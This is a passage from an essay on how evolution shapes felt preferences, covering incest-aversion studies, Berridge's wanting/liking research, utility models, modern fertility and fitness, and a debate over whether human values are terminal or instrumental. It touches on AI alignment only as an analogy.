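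In *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009), Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai instead asked 60 people who had grown up in kibbutz groups about their feelings. Few recalled any sexual aversion to their peers, and many recalled being attracted to some of them. Shor and Simchai think that close-knit groups discouraged romances that would have disrupted the group. Memories of adolescence are not very reliable, but these interviews count against the strong claim that growing up together regularly produces disgust. Both studies fit the weaker claim that it tends to reduce attraction.

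The Taiwanese evidence is better because it doesn't depend on whom people chose. In a minor marriage, a family adopted a little girl and raised her with their son, and the two later had to marry. In a major marriage, the bride arrived as an adult. Taiwan's Japanese colonial government required villagers to report births, deaths, marriages and divorces within ten days, and the anthropologist Arthur Wolf used these registers to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages. He later restricted his analysis to women born after 1890 because the early entries were less reliable.

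Couples in minor marriages divorced more often and had roughly 30 per cent fewer children. The effect was strongest when the girl had joined the household before she was about three. Wolf found no such shortfall in children among adopted girls who married somebody else. Bad treatment, poor food or resentment could lower adopted girls' fertility, but they don't easily explain why the choice of husband should matter.

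Many of these couples still had children, so people could overcome the aversion, if that is the right word, under enough pressure from their parents. According to a summary, published by Grantome, of a later project on minor marriages, most scientists accept the danger of inbreeding as the ultimate cause of the aversion, but its proximate cause is an open question. Sleeping in the same room, sharing meals and smelling alike might all contribute.

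### Why not just a doorbell?

Whatever the mechanism, the Taiwanese brides didn't choose their feelings about the boys they grew up with, and those feelings affected what they did. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, borrows the term "vicarious selector" for an inner mechanism that rejects a bad action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Without this mechanism, natural selection would instead eliminate the animals that swallowed poisonous berries.

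A reflex could also make an animal spit out a berry, so why should the berry taste horrible? *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes a character in the novel *Catch-22* who asks why God didn't warn us with a doorbell, or with blue and red neon tubes, instead of pain.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to replace pain with a warning signal. His leprosy patients had lost the feeling in their hands and kept injuring them, so his team built gloves with pressure sensors that set off a light or a buzzer. The patients often ignored the warning. The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling, but patients switched the device off when they wanted to finish what they were doing. People can ignore a signal that only gives them information. Pain has to influence the choice itself, and it works better when the person can't disconnect it.

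A felt preference therefore seems to involve at least a pleasant or unpleasant experience and a pull towards or away from something. The two usually occur together, so it's natural to assume that we want chocolate because we like it.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting a reward and liking it can occur separately. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips and sticks out its tongue, and one that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Human babies make similar faces, so researchers use these reactions to measure what Berridge calls "liking". They measure "wanting" by what an animal will approach, work for or eat.

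Many scientists once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, caused pleasure. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats wouldn't eat or drink, and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them through a tube. Yet they licked their lips when sugar solution entered their mouths, as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste if nausea followed it, and then gaped when they tasted it again. Apparently, the rats could still like food without wanting it.

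The opposite also happens. Electrical stimulation of part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, can make a well-fed rat eat eagerly. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein watched the faces of such rats and saw no more signs of "liking" the food than before. The word is in quotation marks because a lick of the lips doesn't prove that a rat feels anything. But the experiments show that the brain can increase the drive to eat without making food taste better.

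Mike Robinson and Berridge went further in *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"* (2013). They trained rats with two levers. When one slid out of the wall, the rat received sugar solution in its mouth, and when the other did, it received a solution much saltier than sea water. The rats soon approached the sugar lever and kept as far from the salt lever as they could. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that caused a severe salt shortage in their bodies, which they had never experienced. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled at it, before tasting any more salt.

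The lever became attractive because the rats had learned that it meant salt, and their bodies now signalled a shortage of salt. They can't have been pursuing a remembered pleasure, since every memory they had of that salt was disgusting, and they had no time to learn that it would now taste good. This is very much what Turner's reader had in mind. Genes only had to build a brain in which a shortage of salt changes the appeal of whatever the animal has learned to connect with salt, without specifying anything about levers.

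People's wants can even change without their noticing any feeling. Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) showed people smiling or angry faces too briefly to see consciously. Thirsty participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the smiling faces than after the angry ones, although they reported no difference in mood. So some effects we credit to feelings seem to happen without them, or at least without any that people can report.

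### One scale for cold and lettuce

An animal's wants eventually conflict. If it is cold and hungry, for example, it may have to leave its shelter to eat, and warmth and food have no common unit. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in *Pleasure* (1992) that pleasure serves as that unit, and that the animal adds up the pleasure and displeasure of each option and chooses the one with the best total.

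This works only if pleasure depends on what the body needs at that moment, and Cabanac had shown that it does. People who are too hot enjoy putting a hand in cool water, but people who are already chilled find the same water unpleasant. How pleasant the water feels therefore indicates whether the whole body is too hot or too cold, which the water's temperature alone doesn't.

In one of Cabanac's tests, people played a video game in a room that gradually got colder. In separate sessions, they had rated how much they enjoyed the game and how unpleasant they found the cold. If someone rates the game +30 and the cold −10 at first, −30 after half an hour and −50 by the end, her total falls from +20 to 0 to −20, so she should leave after about half an hour. Cabanac found that he could predict people's choices fairly well by adding up their ratings. Iguanas made a similar trade-off. With a heat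 lamp and plain food at one end of their enclosure and lettuce at the cold end, they went for the lettuce less often as the cold end got colder.

The iguana results are good evidence that the animals trade food against warmth, but much weaker evidence that pleasure guides the choice, since a brain might compare the two without feeling either. The human results support Cabanac's claim more directly, though people may adjust their ratings to fit what they expect to do. The common scale also faces Hamidi and Deacon's objection about lethal limits, but an animal could still use it for ordinary choices if the displeasure of cold grew steeply enough near the danger point.

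### The disappointment of California

People who think about moving to California usually expect the weather to make them much happier, but Californians are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists distinguish between decision utility, which guides a choice, and experienced utility, the satisfaction the result brings. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, ask why natural selection would let the two differ.

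Their explanation depends on two limits of the brain. Feelings can only be so strong, so utility has to lie between 0 and 1. People also can't reliably tell very similar utilities apart, so they may pick the worse of two options that feel almost the same. A thermometer with only ten marks is most useful to a doctor if the marks run from 35 to 42 degrees rather than from 0 to 100. Similarly, a limited range of feeling guides choices best if it is spread over the outcomes a person is likely to face next.

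In the model, a person makes two choices, x₁ and x₂. Her total fitness is z = z₁ + z₂, where

z₁ = f₁(x₁) + s₁

z₂ = γz₁ + f₂(x₁, x₂) + s₂.

The functions f₁ and f₂ give the expected results of her choices, s₁ and s₂ are luck, and γ is the share of her early success that carries over. When differences too small to notice become tiny, the best utility functions are simple steps. Before the first choice, utility is 1 if total fitness is above

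(1 + γ)f₁* + f₂*

and 0 if it is below, where the stars mark what the best choices would yield on average. Once z₁ is known, the step moves to

(1 + γ)z₁ + f₂*.

Suppose γ is 0, f₁* is 10 and f₂* is 5. A woman's standard for a happy outcome is 15 before she moves to California. The move goes very well, with a z₁ of 14, so her standard rises to 14 + 5 = 19. Then she has slightly bad luck and ends up with a total of 18, which disappoints her even though it is well above the standard she had when she decided to move. If z₁ had been only 7, her standard would have dropped to 12, and a total of 13 would have pleased her, although she had expected anything under 15 to make her miserable.

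Real feelings come in degrees. Robson and Samuelson show that the steps between levels of feeling become smaller and more numerous if the person knows things about her surroundings that selection couldn't take into account, but the standard still shifts.

In the model, she would choose worse if she saw this coming. Her standard adjusts to whatever happened, so if the best result she can expect from her second choice doesn't depend on the first, her expected utility afterwards is always 1/2. If she foresaw that, she would have no reason to care where she moved.

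In another of their examples, x₁ is an investment between 0 and 1, such as effort spent on learning a skill. It costs x₁² now and, if she uses it well, brings 2x₁ later. With γ = 1 the early cost counts twice, so total fitness is

−2x₁² + 2x₁.

Someone who doesn't foresee the adjustment invests 1/2, which is the best choice and yields 0.5. If she does foresee it, she expects to get used to the early hardship, so she ignores it and invests everything. This makes her look patient, but it yields 0 and doesn't help her fitness.

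Some psychologists conclude from the California findings that we should choose according to the satisfaction we'll actually get. Robson and Samuelson reply that this would lower fitness, but add that people may have no reason to make fitness their standard. Their model explains why a choice that disappoints us can still be the one selection favors. It doesn't establish that our disappointments arose this way. It also doesn't explain why Berridge's rats wanted salt with no good experience to anticipate, because it treats both utilities as feelings that a person anticipates.

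### Could feelings do nothing at all?

Everything so far has treated feelings as causes, as when an animal spits out a berry because it tastes bitter. But perhaps brain activity alone makes the animal spit out the berry, and the bitterness only accompanies that activity. The biologist Thomas Huxley suggested in 1874 that consciousness is like a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine produces but which has no effect on the engine. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism.

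William James attacked it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), with an argument from evolution:

1. Pleasures mostly go with things that are good for us, and pains with things that harm us.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, selection can explain this. Animals that enjoyed being burned would have sought out fire and died.
3. If feelings have no effects, selection can't favour one feeling over another. Burning might as well be delightful and breathing an agony.
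4. The match would then be an extraordinary coincidence, so feelings probably do have effects.

James knew about exceptions such as drunkenness. He replied that they concern things that are not vital to life or that not everyone experiences, where selection would have had the least chance to correct them.

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the epiphenomenalist's best-known answer in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Selection favoured the polar bear's coat for its warmth, and a warm coat is bound to be heavy, even though the weight is a nuisance. Similarly, pain could be an unavoidable by-product of a brain state that selection favoured because it makes us pull a hand out of the fire.

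This shows that a useless trait can spread along with a useful one, but it doesn't answer James's question of why the state that pulls back the hand hurts instead of tickling or feeling like a warm bath. We know that a warm coat is heavy because it contains a lot of fur, but we have no similar explanation for the pain. The epiphenomenalist can say that a basic law of nature connects the state to the pain, but that leaves the coincidence James pointed out, because the law just happens to link unpleasant feelings to the states that make us avoid things.

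Giving feelings effects doesn't by itself remove the coincidence. If agony made animals approach things and delight made them flee, selection would favour animals that felt agony at the sight of food and delight in a fire. So James also needs pain to cause avoidance rather than approach, and an epiphenomenalist can ask why that law should hold. The most natural answer is that wanting pain to stop is part of what pain is, so a feeling that made people ask for more, and that they had no wish to end, wouldn't be pain.

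That answer saves James's argument but changes what it supports. If pain is partly a matter of what it makes us do, it may simply be a process in the brain, with all the effects of that process. The argument is then a good reason to think that feelings affect what we do, but not that they are anything more than brain processes. Berridge's results limit it further. If wanting can make an animal act even without liking, pleasure needn't be what pushes us towards each meal, though it could still help teach us which meals to want.

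## Do people today behave as if they were maximising fitness?

Hunger, desire, fear and affection helped our ancestors leave descendants, and they could still help people do so today, even though no part of the brain tracks the number of descendants. We can test this without knowing what people are thinking, by counting their children and grandchildren and asking whether they would have had more if they had behaved differently.

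### How many children do people have, and how many do they want?

According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), women had 2.2 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about five in the 1960s. Where few people die young, a generation needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks, 131 are now below that level, and 68 per cent of the world's people live in them. Women in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine have fewer than one child on average. The average is still four or more in about one country in eight, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa.

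Other estimates differ a little. Axios' *Historic first* (2026), which uses US Census Bureau data, reports that more than 71 per cent of people lived in countries at or below replacement in 2023, up from 45 per cent in 2013. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who calculate that the world had at most 2.19 births per woman in 2026, just under the 2.20 they think it needs to replace itself. The UN's figure for that year is 2.23, and the two researchers accept that measurement error could explain a gap this small. Yearly rates also drop when women put off having children, even if they eventually have just as many. But 72 countries and areas had fallen below 2.1 by 1994, too long ago for postponement alone to explain why birth rates are low.

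Low birth rates don't by themselves show low fitness, because fitness is measured relative to rival gene variants. If every couple in a country had one child, the population would halve each generation and no variant would gain on any other. But the figures do show that hardly anyone takes the opportunity to increase their fitness. Where the average is 1.5 children, a couple who raised five would pass on far more copies of their genes than their neighbours, and many couples in rich countries could keep five children alive and healthy.

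Some people have fewer children than they would like. UNFPA (2025), the UN's sexual and reproductive health agency, surveyed adults in 14 countries with the polling company YouGov, and one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted. According to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the results, *State of World Population 2025*, 11 per cent expected to have too few and 7 per cent too many. More than half of respondents said economic problems stood in the way of having as many as they wanted. Among those over 50, 40 per cent had not had the number they wanted, though that figure doesn't separate those who had too few from those who had too many.

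However, the number of children people want is small. Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?* reports that two was the most common ideal in every country in the survey, chosen by 38 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men. UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) describes a much larger survey, of more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. Two was again the ideal in most parts of the world, although the average was higher in some regions. If all these people had the number they wanted, birth rates in many countries would rise, but people would still have far fewer children than they could raise.

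Money and housing are the limits people mention most, and a defender of fitness-maximising could argue that they limit people just as the supply of caterpillars limits a pair of great tits. But the world was much poorer in 1970, when women had 4.8 children on average. A couple in Madrid or Seoul could usually have a third child if they gave up some of the housing, schooling and free evenings they also want. Someone who cared only about descendants would make that trade, for example by having the children share a bedroom. And when UNFPA asked why people have children, 80 per cent said the joy of parenthood was a key factor, and a person can get that felt reward from two children.

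### Two expectations about modern behaviour

Researchers who study human evolution disagree about whether any of this should surprise us. Human behavioural ecologists, most of them anthropologists, work out which behaviour would leave the most descendants in given circumstances, and then check whether people behave that way. Nicholas Blurton Jones (1986) did this for !Kung women in the Kalahari, who typically gave birth about four years apart. Shorter gaps meant more births, but mothers carried small children and heavy loads of food over long distances, and more of the children died. He calculated that gaps of about four years left the most survivors. Other anthropologists have questioned the result, but the reasoning shows why having as many babies as possible doesn't always leave the most descendants.

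William Irons (1979) found that richer men among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran had more surviving children than poorer men. He proposed that people strive for whatever their culture counts as success because success has usually brought descendants. Among the Kipsigis of rural Kenya, men's payments for wives varied much as a model of the reproductive benefits predicted.

Symons, Tooby and Cosmides see people as adaptation-executers. They expect modern behaviour to reflect evolved mechanisms, whether or not they still raise fitness. If this view is right, counting a person's children would reveal very little about the mechanisms selection built.

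The two camps agree more than they seem to. Behavioural ecologists don't think that a Kalahari mother calculates how many descendants she will have, and Tooby and Cosmides don't think that people behave the same way everywhere. They disagree about how far human flexibility extends. If it extends to life in modern cities, small families there should leave more descendants in the long run, despite appearances. If it doesn't, people should go on following the old cues while the number of their descendants falls. The prediction made by Symons and his allies is easier to satisfy, since nearly any failure to maximise fitness is compatible with it. Such failures are good evidence for it only when they can also say which cues people will follow.

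### Could a small family leave more grandchildren?

The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds often lay fewer eggs than they could because chicks in an overcrowded nest starve. Something similar might be true of people in a modern economy. Few children in Albuquerque starve, but children with many siblings may get less schooling and less help with a first house, and so might have fewer children of their own.

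Suppose that each child from a two-child family goes on to have two children, which makes four grandchildren. Three children will produce fewer than four grandchildren only if they average less than

4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33

children each. The arrival of a third child would therefore have to cut the size of each child's own future family by more than a third. Five children would have to average fewer than 0.8.

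In *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness Among New Mexican Men?* (1995), Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested whether men who had fewer children ended up with more grandchildren. Between 1990 and 1993 they interviewed a representative sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque about their families. They found that men with more children had more grandchildren. Children with many siblings got less education and earned less, but their lower earnings didn't reduce the number of children they had by nearly enough to cancel the advantage their fathers gained from having larger families.

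The study followed families for only two generations and relied on what the men remembered or chose to mention. Family sizes also weren't assigned at random. A devout man with seven children may pass on his religion along with his genes, and his children may have large families for that reason. A man who wanted two children but had seven might have fewer grandchildren. This could make large families look more successful than they would be for other men, but the distortion would have to be enormous for two children to be the best number.

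Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed families for longer in *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness*. They used Swedish records covering four generations, starting with 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people with few children did better in education and income, especially in families that were already well off. However, neither small families nor high social position led to more descendants later on. The number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants they had generations later.

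This study uses records, so it doesn't depend on people remembering every child. Like the Albuquerque study, it has difficulty establishing causes, and some great-grandchildren had not yet been born. It also covers one country during a peaceful and increasingly prosperous century. James Boone and Karen Kessler (1999) had suggested that status might improve fitness only in rare disasters. If famine or war kills mostly poor people, a small rich family could outlast a large poor one, but a century of Swedish records would not show this.

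This explanation requires a very large survival advantage. If one family has three surviving children in every generation and another has two, the first will have 3⁵ = 243 descendants in the fifth generation and the second will have 2⁵ = 32. For the second family to come out ahead after a disaster at that point, its descendants would have to be more than seven times as likely to survive. Disasters like that have happened, and they may well be part of the reason people want status. But we have no evidence that stopping at one child will leave a woman in Stockholm with more descendants.

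### Vining's problem

In *Social Versus Reproductive Success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining argued that if people exploit favourable conditions to spread their genes, those with the most money and status should have the most children. They did in many traditional societies, but in modern ones they had no more children than other people, and often fewer. Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

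Daniel Pérusse (1993) answered him with a study of men in Quebec, *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies*. Like Vining, he found no correlation between a man's status and his number of children. But he also asked the men how many sexual partners they had and how often they had sex with each, and used their answers to estimate how many conceptions would have resulted without contraception.

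Both numbers matter, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again for some time. If a single act has a chance p of leading to conception, the chance of at least one conception with a partner after n acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and adding this up over all of a man's partners gives his potential conceptions. Suppose p is 3 per cent. A man who has sex a hundred times with his wife scores about 0.95. A man who has sex ten times with each of ten women scores about 2.6, although the total number of acts is the same.

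Measured this way, status was strongly related to potential fertility and accounted for up to 62 per cent of the variation in it. Pérusse's interpretation was that high-status men had greater mating success, as they do in many traditional societies, but contraception and monogamy prevented it from producing more children. Symons's side needs this kind of evidence because it identifies the cue that behaviour still follows when doing so no longer leads to more children.

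One weakness of the study is that men may exaggerate their sex lives, and high-status men may exaggerate more. Another is that Pérusse had to assume the men's sex lives would have been the same without contraception, and they surely wouldn't have been. Some of those ten women agreed to a casual affair because they were confident that they wouldn't get pregnant. So the Quebec data are much better evidence that status still attracts partners than of how many children it would have produced without contraception.

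Others have replied that Vining's pattern partly disappears when we look at men and women separately. In *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (2008), Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet used data on British people born in 1958. Men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poor men were more often childless. Women who earned more had fewer children. Counting children per rich household mixes these patterns and can hide both. Nettle and Pollet also compared several societies and found that the link between men's wealth and their number of children was weakest in industrial countries. Their results show that the link Vining missed still exists among men, but they don't show that rich men have nearly as many children as they could support.

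Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) try to explain what the rich do with their money instead of having more children. In their account, skilled work pays so much better than unskilled work in a modern economy that parents gain by investing heavily in each child's education. This investment is also safer because fewer children die. New technology has raised the return on schooling for women as well as men and made paid work more rewarding than work at home, so an extra child costs a well-educated mother more in lost earnings. They add that people now have far more things to spend their money on.

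Parents in past societies also had to divide food and attention among their children, and it could make sense to give each child more until further help made little difference. Foragers reached this point fairly soon, because a boy can learn only so much about hunting. With schooling, parents may not reach it until their child has a second degree. If people evolved to keep investing for as long as it visibly helps their child, they will have few children today and spend heavily on each. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that modern conditions appear to produce lower fertility, and more wealth and consumption, than would maximise fitness.

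This explanation partly supports both camps. People adjust family size to local costs, as the behavioural ecologists argued, and they do it sensibly enough for an economist to predict the direction. But in both Albuquerque and Uppsala, they adjust it towards having children who do well in life, which used to go with having many descendants and no longer does.

### Aren't eight billion people a success?

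The obvious reply to these claims of failure is that about eight billion people are alive, while chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and bonobos together number well under a million. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), a LessWrong post written for a debate about AI, that humans are an enormous success by the standard of natural selection. If our brains were badly matched to the goal of spreading genes, he reasoned, we would expect the species to shrink rather than take over the planet.

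Part of this is right, since people's wants did help to produce the eight billion people alive today. Parents hate to see their children die, and this motivated much of the work on clean water and vaccines. Cannell is also right to resist a standard that counts anything short of the maximum as failure. A chess player can win without finding the best move every time. Human wants are clearly aligned if "aligned" means only that they have led to a great many descendants so far.

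But that is a much weaker claim than that people behave as if they were maximising fitness. A shop can be very profitable even if its manager turns away half the customers, so its yearly profit doesn't show whether it could have made more. To test the stronger claim, we have to compare what people do with what else they could have done, and among the Albuquerque and Swedish families, larger families left more descendants.

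Population size isn't a measure of fitness either, because a gene variant spreads only if its carriers have more offspring than average. If everyone has three surviving children, the population grows by half each generation, but every variant keeps the same share. Selection could also strongly favour a variant in a population that is dying out, if its carriers die out more slowly than the rest.

Cannell could say that he means the number of copies of human genes, not their shares. People have done well on that measure, but chickens have done better, since there are more than twenty billion of them. There are so many because people like eating them, which doesn't show that a hen's wants are well matched to reproduction in a poultry shed. A large population can have many causes, so we have to find out how much of it came from its members' own wants and whether those wants would still produce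 it under present conditions.

Present conditions are less favourable to the argument than the total population suggests. A population reflects the births and deaths of the past century, and it keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall because the large generations born earlier are having children. The United Nations estimates that yearly births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2024, about as many as in the early 1980s. If a country settled at one birth per woman, each generation would be about 48 per cent the size of the one before, and after five generations about a fortieth of the original number would be left. No one knows whether any country will stay at that rate for so long. But if a population of eight billion counts as evidence that our wants serve our genes, a fall to one billion would count against it, and Cannell's argument gives no reason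 to think that people would want more children just because the population was falling.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, makes a different argument in *Have We Really Forsaken Natural Selection?* (2024). She accepts that we don't have fifty-child families, but thinks that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist and keep existing, not only genes. She argues that people care a good deal about this kind of survival, since they want to stay alive and want their family line, their culture and humanity to last. She sees more agreement with natural selection here than she can easily explain.

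The observation counts against anyone who thinks that human beings are indifferent to the future of their kind, but caring about the survival of humanity isn't the same as caring about fitness. A childless man could give his life's savings to prevent a pandemic and be delighted to learn that humanity will last another million years, even if none of his gene variants last with it. And if selection favours anything that lasts, then a granite boulder counts as very successful, and we no longer have much of a test of whether a creature's wants fit what selection favoured in its ancestors.

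### Is selection now producing a wish for children?

Before reliable contraception, people hardly needed to want children to have them. Now the number they have depends more on the number they want. If some people want children more than others for partly genetic reasons, and have more as a result, the genes involved should spread. Selection might then be producing a direct desire for children, which it never did before.

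There is some evidence for each step. In *Behavior Genetic Modeling of Human Fertility* (2001), Joseph Rodgers, Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues compared identical and fraternal Danish twins born in the 1950s. Genetic differences moderately influenced how many children people had, and more strongly influenced the age at which they first *tried* to have a child. Some of the same genetic differences affected both. The age at which someone starts trying is a better sign of wanting a baby than the number of children they have, because the number also depends on health, luck and having a partner.

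Such traits can also evolve quickly in human populations. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) studied church records from Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec where couples used little or no birth control. Between 1799 and 1940, women's age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22, and the researchers attributed much of the change to genes.

A small example shows how fast this might work. Suppose four couples have 0, 1, 3 and 4 children. The average couple has two. But the average *child* comes from a larger family, because big families contribute more children:

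(1 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 4) ÷ 8 = 3.25.

The parents of the next generation, counted once for each child, therefore had 1.25 more children than the average couple. If the heritability of family size is 0.2, the next generation should inherit about a fifth of that difference. All else equal, they would average 2.25 children per couple instead of two.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) built a similar effect into population forecasts in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future*. Their model predicts that birth rates in low-fertility countries will rise again as people from large families make up more of the population, so the world's population will grow larger than the UN expects.

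The example relies heavily on the assumption that all else is equal. Between 1990 and 2024, roughly one generation, world fertility fell by 1.1 births per woman, more than four times the rise in the example. A genetic tendency to have a large family in 1960 may also have little effect on family size in 2020, if it worked through a dislike of the contraceptives available in 1960. In that case, much of each generation's gain disappears when conditions change. Children of large families also resemble their parents for reasons that aren't genetic, such as religion. A religious community can grow quickly by having many children and keeping most of them in the faith, without any change in the genes that influence the desire for babies.

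Genetic studies suggest that selection is acting on many things besides the wish for children. Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) searched the DNA of 785,604 people of European ancestry for variants associated with having more children or with having none. They found 43 places in the genome, involving such things as the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and the age of menopause. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that variants associated with longer education had become slightly less common in Iceland over most of the twentieth century because their carriers had fewer children. Neither result rules out selection for wanting children, but both show that a variant can spread today in other ways.

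People also have children through carelessness. One in three adults in UNFPA's survey had experienced an unintended pregnancy, and UNFPA's *The real fertility crisis* (2025) reports that about half of all pregnancies are unintended. Selection could therefore favour people who forget their pills, as it favours people who want a baby.

Even if selection did strengthen the longing for children, wanting children would still differ from wanting to maximise fitness. A couple with a strong wish for a child may be entirely content with an adopted one, or may stop at two because two are enough to make them happy. Selection could still favour the wish, because a woman who had it would probably have more descendants than a woman who didn't.

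## Are felt preferences terminal values or only evolution's instruments?

Couples in rich countries could raise more children than they do, but they spend the time and money on other things they care about. Goetz doesn't dispute this. In *Uncategories and empty categories*, he insisted that he had denied only that people's values are terminal, not that people have them.

Goetz cared about the word because he was criticising proposals for an AI that would act on human values with people's errors removed. Anyone building such an AI has to decide which human behaviour expresses values and which is error. The only method Goetz knew was to trace each value back to the terminal values it serves, keep those and discard the rest. But he thought that anyone who did this would discard everything people consciously value and be left with statements about genes.

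### Goetz's case

His argument runs:

1. A system's terminal values are whatever the system optimises.
2. What a system optimises depends on what gives it feedback and corrects its errors, not on anyone's point of view.
3. For human beings, that is reproductive success.
4. Therefore reproductive success is the terminal value, and everything people feel they value is instrumental.

Goetz adds that felt values are poor candidates for terminal values. They contradict each other, as when someone wants both to eat cake and to have a smaller waist. They change quickly, within one life and from one society to the next, whereas genetic values serve nothing else and therefore, he argues, stay the same. We would rather be rid of many of our felt values. He also thinks that nobody can distinguish them from biases. A man who hires his neighbour's son instead of a stranger may be acting on loyalty, or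 he may be mistaken about who would do the job best.

We might try to avoid these problems by counting only our simplest likes and dislikes as values. Goetz objects that someone who followed only those, and did so more accurately, would behave differently from actual people. He also sees no reason why a bodily reaction such as sweating should overrule a considered judgement. We share most of these reactions with other mammals, and he thinks a list of human values should include some that dogs and pigs don't have.

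These difficulties make it hard to write a short, consistent list of what people value, but they don't show that felt values are means to something else. A mother may love two sons who can't stand each other, and she doesn't love either of them as a means. A boy may love dinosaurs for their own sake at six and find them boring at ten.

The point about biases is harder to answer, but we can often recognise an error by correcting a belief and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose a man drives 800 miles because he is afraid of dying in a plane crash, and a friend shows him that the drive is more dangerous. If he then books a flight, he was mistaken about how to stay alive. If he still drives and says that he can't bear being in the air, he wants to avoid the feeling itself. This test won't settle every case, because people can be muddled about their own reasons, but it doesn't require any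 knowledge of genes. Reproductive success would be a worse test, because by that standard a happy couple's use of contraception and the critic's faithfulness to his fiancée would both be errors.

Another reader defended Goetz with an argument about trade-offs. People constantly give up some of one thing they value to get more of another, and he thought that a choice between two instrumental values requires a terminal value to rank the options. That is right when both really are instrumental. Someone who wants either of two jobs only for the money can compare the salaries. But the critic answered that a person can also weigh terminal values directly against each other. Suppose a woman's choices fit the formula

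U = 3m + 2c,

where m is the number of evenings a month that she spends with her mother and c is the number of concerts she goes to. She'll give up one concert for an extra evening with her mother, but not two. U describes how much she cares about each. It isn't a further thing that she is trying to get, and neither her mother nor the music is a means to it.

### Minds, love and entropy

The critic mainly replied that evolution can't have terminal values because it has no mind. Goetz's defender had called inclusive fitness terminal because terminal values exist for their own sake, and selection keeps replacing less fit things with fitter ones. The critic answered that "sakes" are mental concepts, so nothing outside a mind exists for the sake of anything. A river wears away soft rock and leaves hard rock, so its bed becomes harder over time, but the river doesn't value hardness.

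He also proposed that you can tell a person has reached a terminal value when she stops caring how the value got there and cares only about fulfilling it. His example was love, which he thinks is terminal if you don't care how your brain implements it. Maya's love for her adopted brother seems to pass this test. If a psychologist told her that her affection came from seeing her mother feed him as a baby, she would probably find this interesting and still love him.

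The test gives some wrong answers, though. A commuter may not care how he came to want to catch the 8:15 train, but he wants to catch it only because it takes him to work. A woman may want to be thin for its own sake until she learns how much advertising had to do with it, and then wish she could stop wanting it. A better test would be whether a person would still want something after learning that it leads to nothing else they want. The commuter loses interest in the 8:15 when he hears that his office is closed. Maya would still care about her brother after learning that he does nothing for her genes or her reputation, but it is harder to say whether she would if he did nothing for her happiness.

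Finally, the critic argued that if we trace values back to their causes, we have no reason to stop at evolution:

1. Suppose that the ultimate cause of our wants determines what our terminal value is.
2. Evolution is a physical process, and like all physical processes it obeys the second law of thermodynamics. Under this law, the total entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases.
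3. Our terminal value would then be more entropy.
4. Nobody believes this, so the ultimate cause of our wants doesn't determine our terminal value.

Someone else in the discussion made a similar point by noting that we can also trace the reason for all our values back to atoms.

Goetz answered that atoms don't push a species or its values in any particular direction, so the system is "bounded at 'the bottom' by selection". He granted that people technically increase entropy, as everything does, but said any intelligent analysis would notice that they reduce it locally. For example, a body keeps itself in order by turning food into heat. For Goetz, the source of the feedback is what matters, and for people that source is reproduction.

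He is right about entropy, because selection makes some gene variants more common than others through their effects on reproduction, and nothing comparable happens with entropy. A man who burns less fuel than his neighbours increases entropy more slowly, but no process makes people like him rarer for that reason.

But reproduction isn't the only source of feedback, since people also learn from warmth and taste. If a system's terminal value is whatever its feedback improves, then a population's terminal value may be reproductive success, but the values a person learns over a lifetime will be closer to good food, warmth and affection. Customs also get feedback, because people copy some and drop others. Vows of celibacy have spread for centuries because people admired those who took them, even though celibate people leave no children. Goetz's rule excludes entropy as a terminal value, but it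 gives a different answer for each system, so it doesn't show that fitness is a person's terminal value.

### Two meanings of "terminal"

Goetz and his critic use "terminal value" differently. Goetz means the criterion that shaped a system, while his critic means the end at which the system's own reasoning stops. A woman may say that she is saving money to visit her sister, and that she wants to visit because she loves her sister, and then have nothing to add. A biologist can explain why people love their sisters, but that explanation isn't one of her reasons.

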